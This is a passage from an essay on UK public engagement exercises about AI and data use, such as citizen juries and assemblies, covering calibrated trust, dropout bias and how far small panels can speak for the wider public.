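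Other recent exercises have similar gaps. Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice*, a June 2026 summary of talks by people who run them, describes three:

- For the Home Office, members of the public considered AI that would answer non-urgent police calls, find patterns in data or predict crime. They agreed on four positive principles and four things to watch out for.
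- The Royal Academy of Engineering brought the public together with experts and entrepreneurs at five "People's AI Stewardship Summits" across the UK.
- The innovation charity Nesta worked with Beam, a company whose AI tool writes up social care conversations. After focus groups and deliberative polling, in which people learn about an issue before giving their opinion, 74% agreed that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks.

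The summary includes no example of a decision that changed because of any of these. Speakers and audiences at these talks repeatedly raised the problem of getting decision-makers to honour what the public had said.

Beam's result is favourable to its product, but the participants were far from naive. They worried most about inaccuracies and over-reliance, the risks that research on calibration would also suggest. The 74% figure cannot show whether learning about the tool raised or lowered support, because that depends on the initial level of support.

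Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead if some participants leave. Connected by Data reports that recent evaluations often found too few AI sceptics among participants, because they either did not come or dropped out. If 60 people start an assembly with 30 in favour of an AI system and 30 against, and ten opponents go home early, support rises from 50% to 60% although nobody has changed their mind. The organisers might mistake this for persuasion, even if the opponents left because they were bored or annoyed. Organisers should report the starting views of those who left and ask why they left.

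A jury also needs some freedom to define the problem. A jury of Brussels residents discussed an AI system that would distribute scarce electricity during brownouts. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* found that the jury helped people be heard and make sense of the issue, but that the process narrowed the problems they could raise. A resident who would rather spend the money on preventing brownouts may have little to contribute to a discussion of how AI should manage them.

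### Can more caution be a success?

If the aim is calibrated trust, people who like a system less after learning about it may have come to understand it better, whereas the deficit model assumes they have misunderstood something. In the 2016 dialogue, people who were used to sharing data online were quicker to see the value of data science, but Ipsos MORI found that they were often better at spotting risks too, so their experience did not guarantee support.

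In *What ifs*, Ditchfield et al. (2024) gave people in the UK information about specific public sector uses of data and studied how they thought about those uses. Imagining what might happen helped participants to question the uses critically. Ditchfield et al. reject the idea that people imagine things only because they lack information. For example, a parent who asks what a future government might do with linked school records may know exactly what the present government plans.

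Neither study measured whether caution brought people's trust closer to how well the systems actually worked. An engagement exercise could measure this by asking people to estimate how well a system works before and after they see the evidence. In the invented example below, a jury considers an AI tool that writes notes for social workers, and careful tests have found serious mistakes in 10% of its notes.

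| | Average estimate of notes with a serious mistake | Distance from the truth | Support for using the notes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jury meets | 2% | 8 points | 70% |
| After seeing balanced evidence | 9% | 1 point | 30% |
| After hearing only one alarming story | 40% | 30 points | 15% |

Balanced evidence lowers support by 40 points, and the jury is a success because people had trusted the tool too much and no longer do. They might still be happy for it to be used by social workers who check every note, so the organisers should ask about that separately. The alarming story also makes people cautious, but that is not a success, because the evidence doesn't support their caution and they end up further from the truth than when they arrived.

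This test would not work for the question of whether a council should make predictions about families at all, because that question has no error rate to compare with people's answers. People may still be able to draw useful distinctions. When Data into Action consulted residents of Cheshire and Merseyside, they had high trust in the NHS with health data, but their trust dropped once the data left health contexts, and they firmly opposed access for social media and insurance companies. The NHS can learn from these answers which uses people would regard as a betrayal, which a single favourable figure would not show.

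### People who were not in the room

More than 1.5 million people live in the Liverpool City Region, so fewer than one in 25,000 took part in the assembly. The others did not hear or question the experts. The Royal Society's *Engagement as a mode of operation*, a note on a 2019 workshop, identifies this as a basic limit of small-group dialogue, since participants go home and the discussion has little effect on the wider public.

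Organisers can therefore go wrong by treating participants' informed views as everyone's. *Engagement and Co-Design* warns that British data protection law is concerned with what people reasonably expect to happen to their data, not with what they would expect if they knew more. Even if 80% of a well-briefed jury accepts a use of hospital records, most patients may still not know about it. For the same reason, it is risky for Rempel, in *The Community Charter on Data and AI*, to call the Liverpool charter an "actionable social license". The 59 participants cannot grant such a licence for everyone else, however carefully the organisers chose them.

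Engagement can still give outsiders grounds for trust if they can see that it changes what an organisation does. A resident who missed the assembly may reasonably give some weight to the conclusions of 59 local people with no commercial interest, much as she might rely on a charity or a university team. She would need to know how the organisers chose them, who briefed them and what happened to their recommendations. According to the Royal Society, participants often begin by asking what will happen as a result. It recommends engagement that continues over time, can demonstrably influence policy and is visible to people who are not taking part.

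According to Icarus' *Citizen's Jury evaluation*, a panel of around 20 residents helped Camden Council in London develop a charter for its use of data, and a year later the council organised a panel to assess how usable the charter was and how officials had applied it. A follow-up like this makes it harder for a council to adopt principles and then forget them. However, the check was not fully independent, because the council organised both panels. Residents would have more evidence for judging whether to trust the council if such a panel could choose which projects to examine and the council had to answer its criticisms in public.
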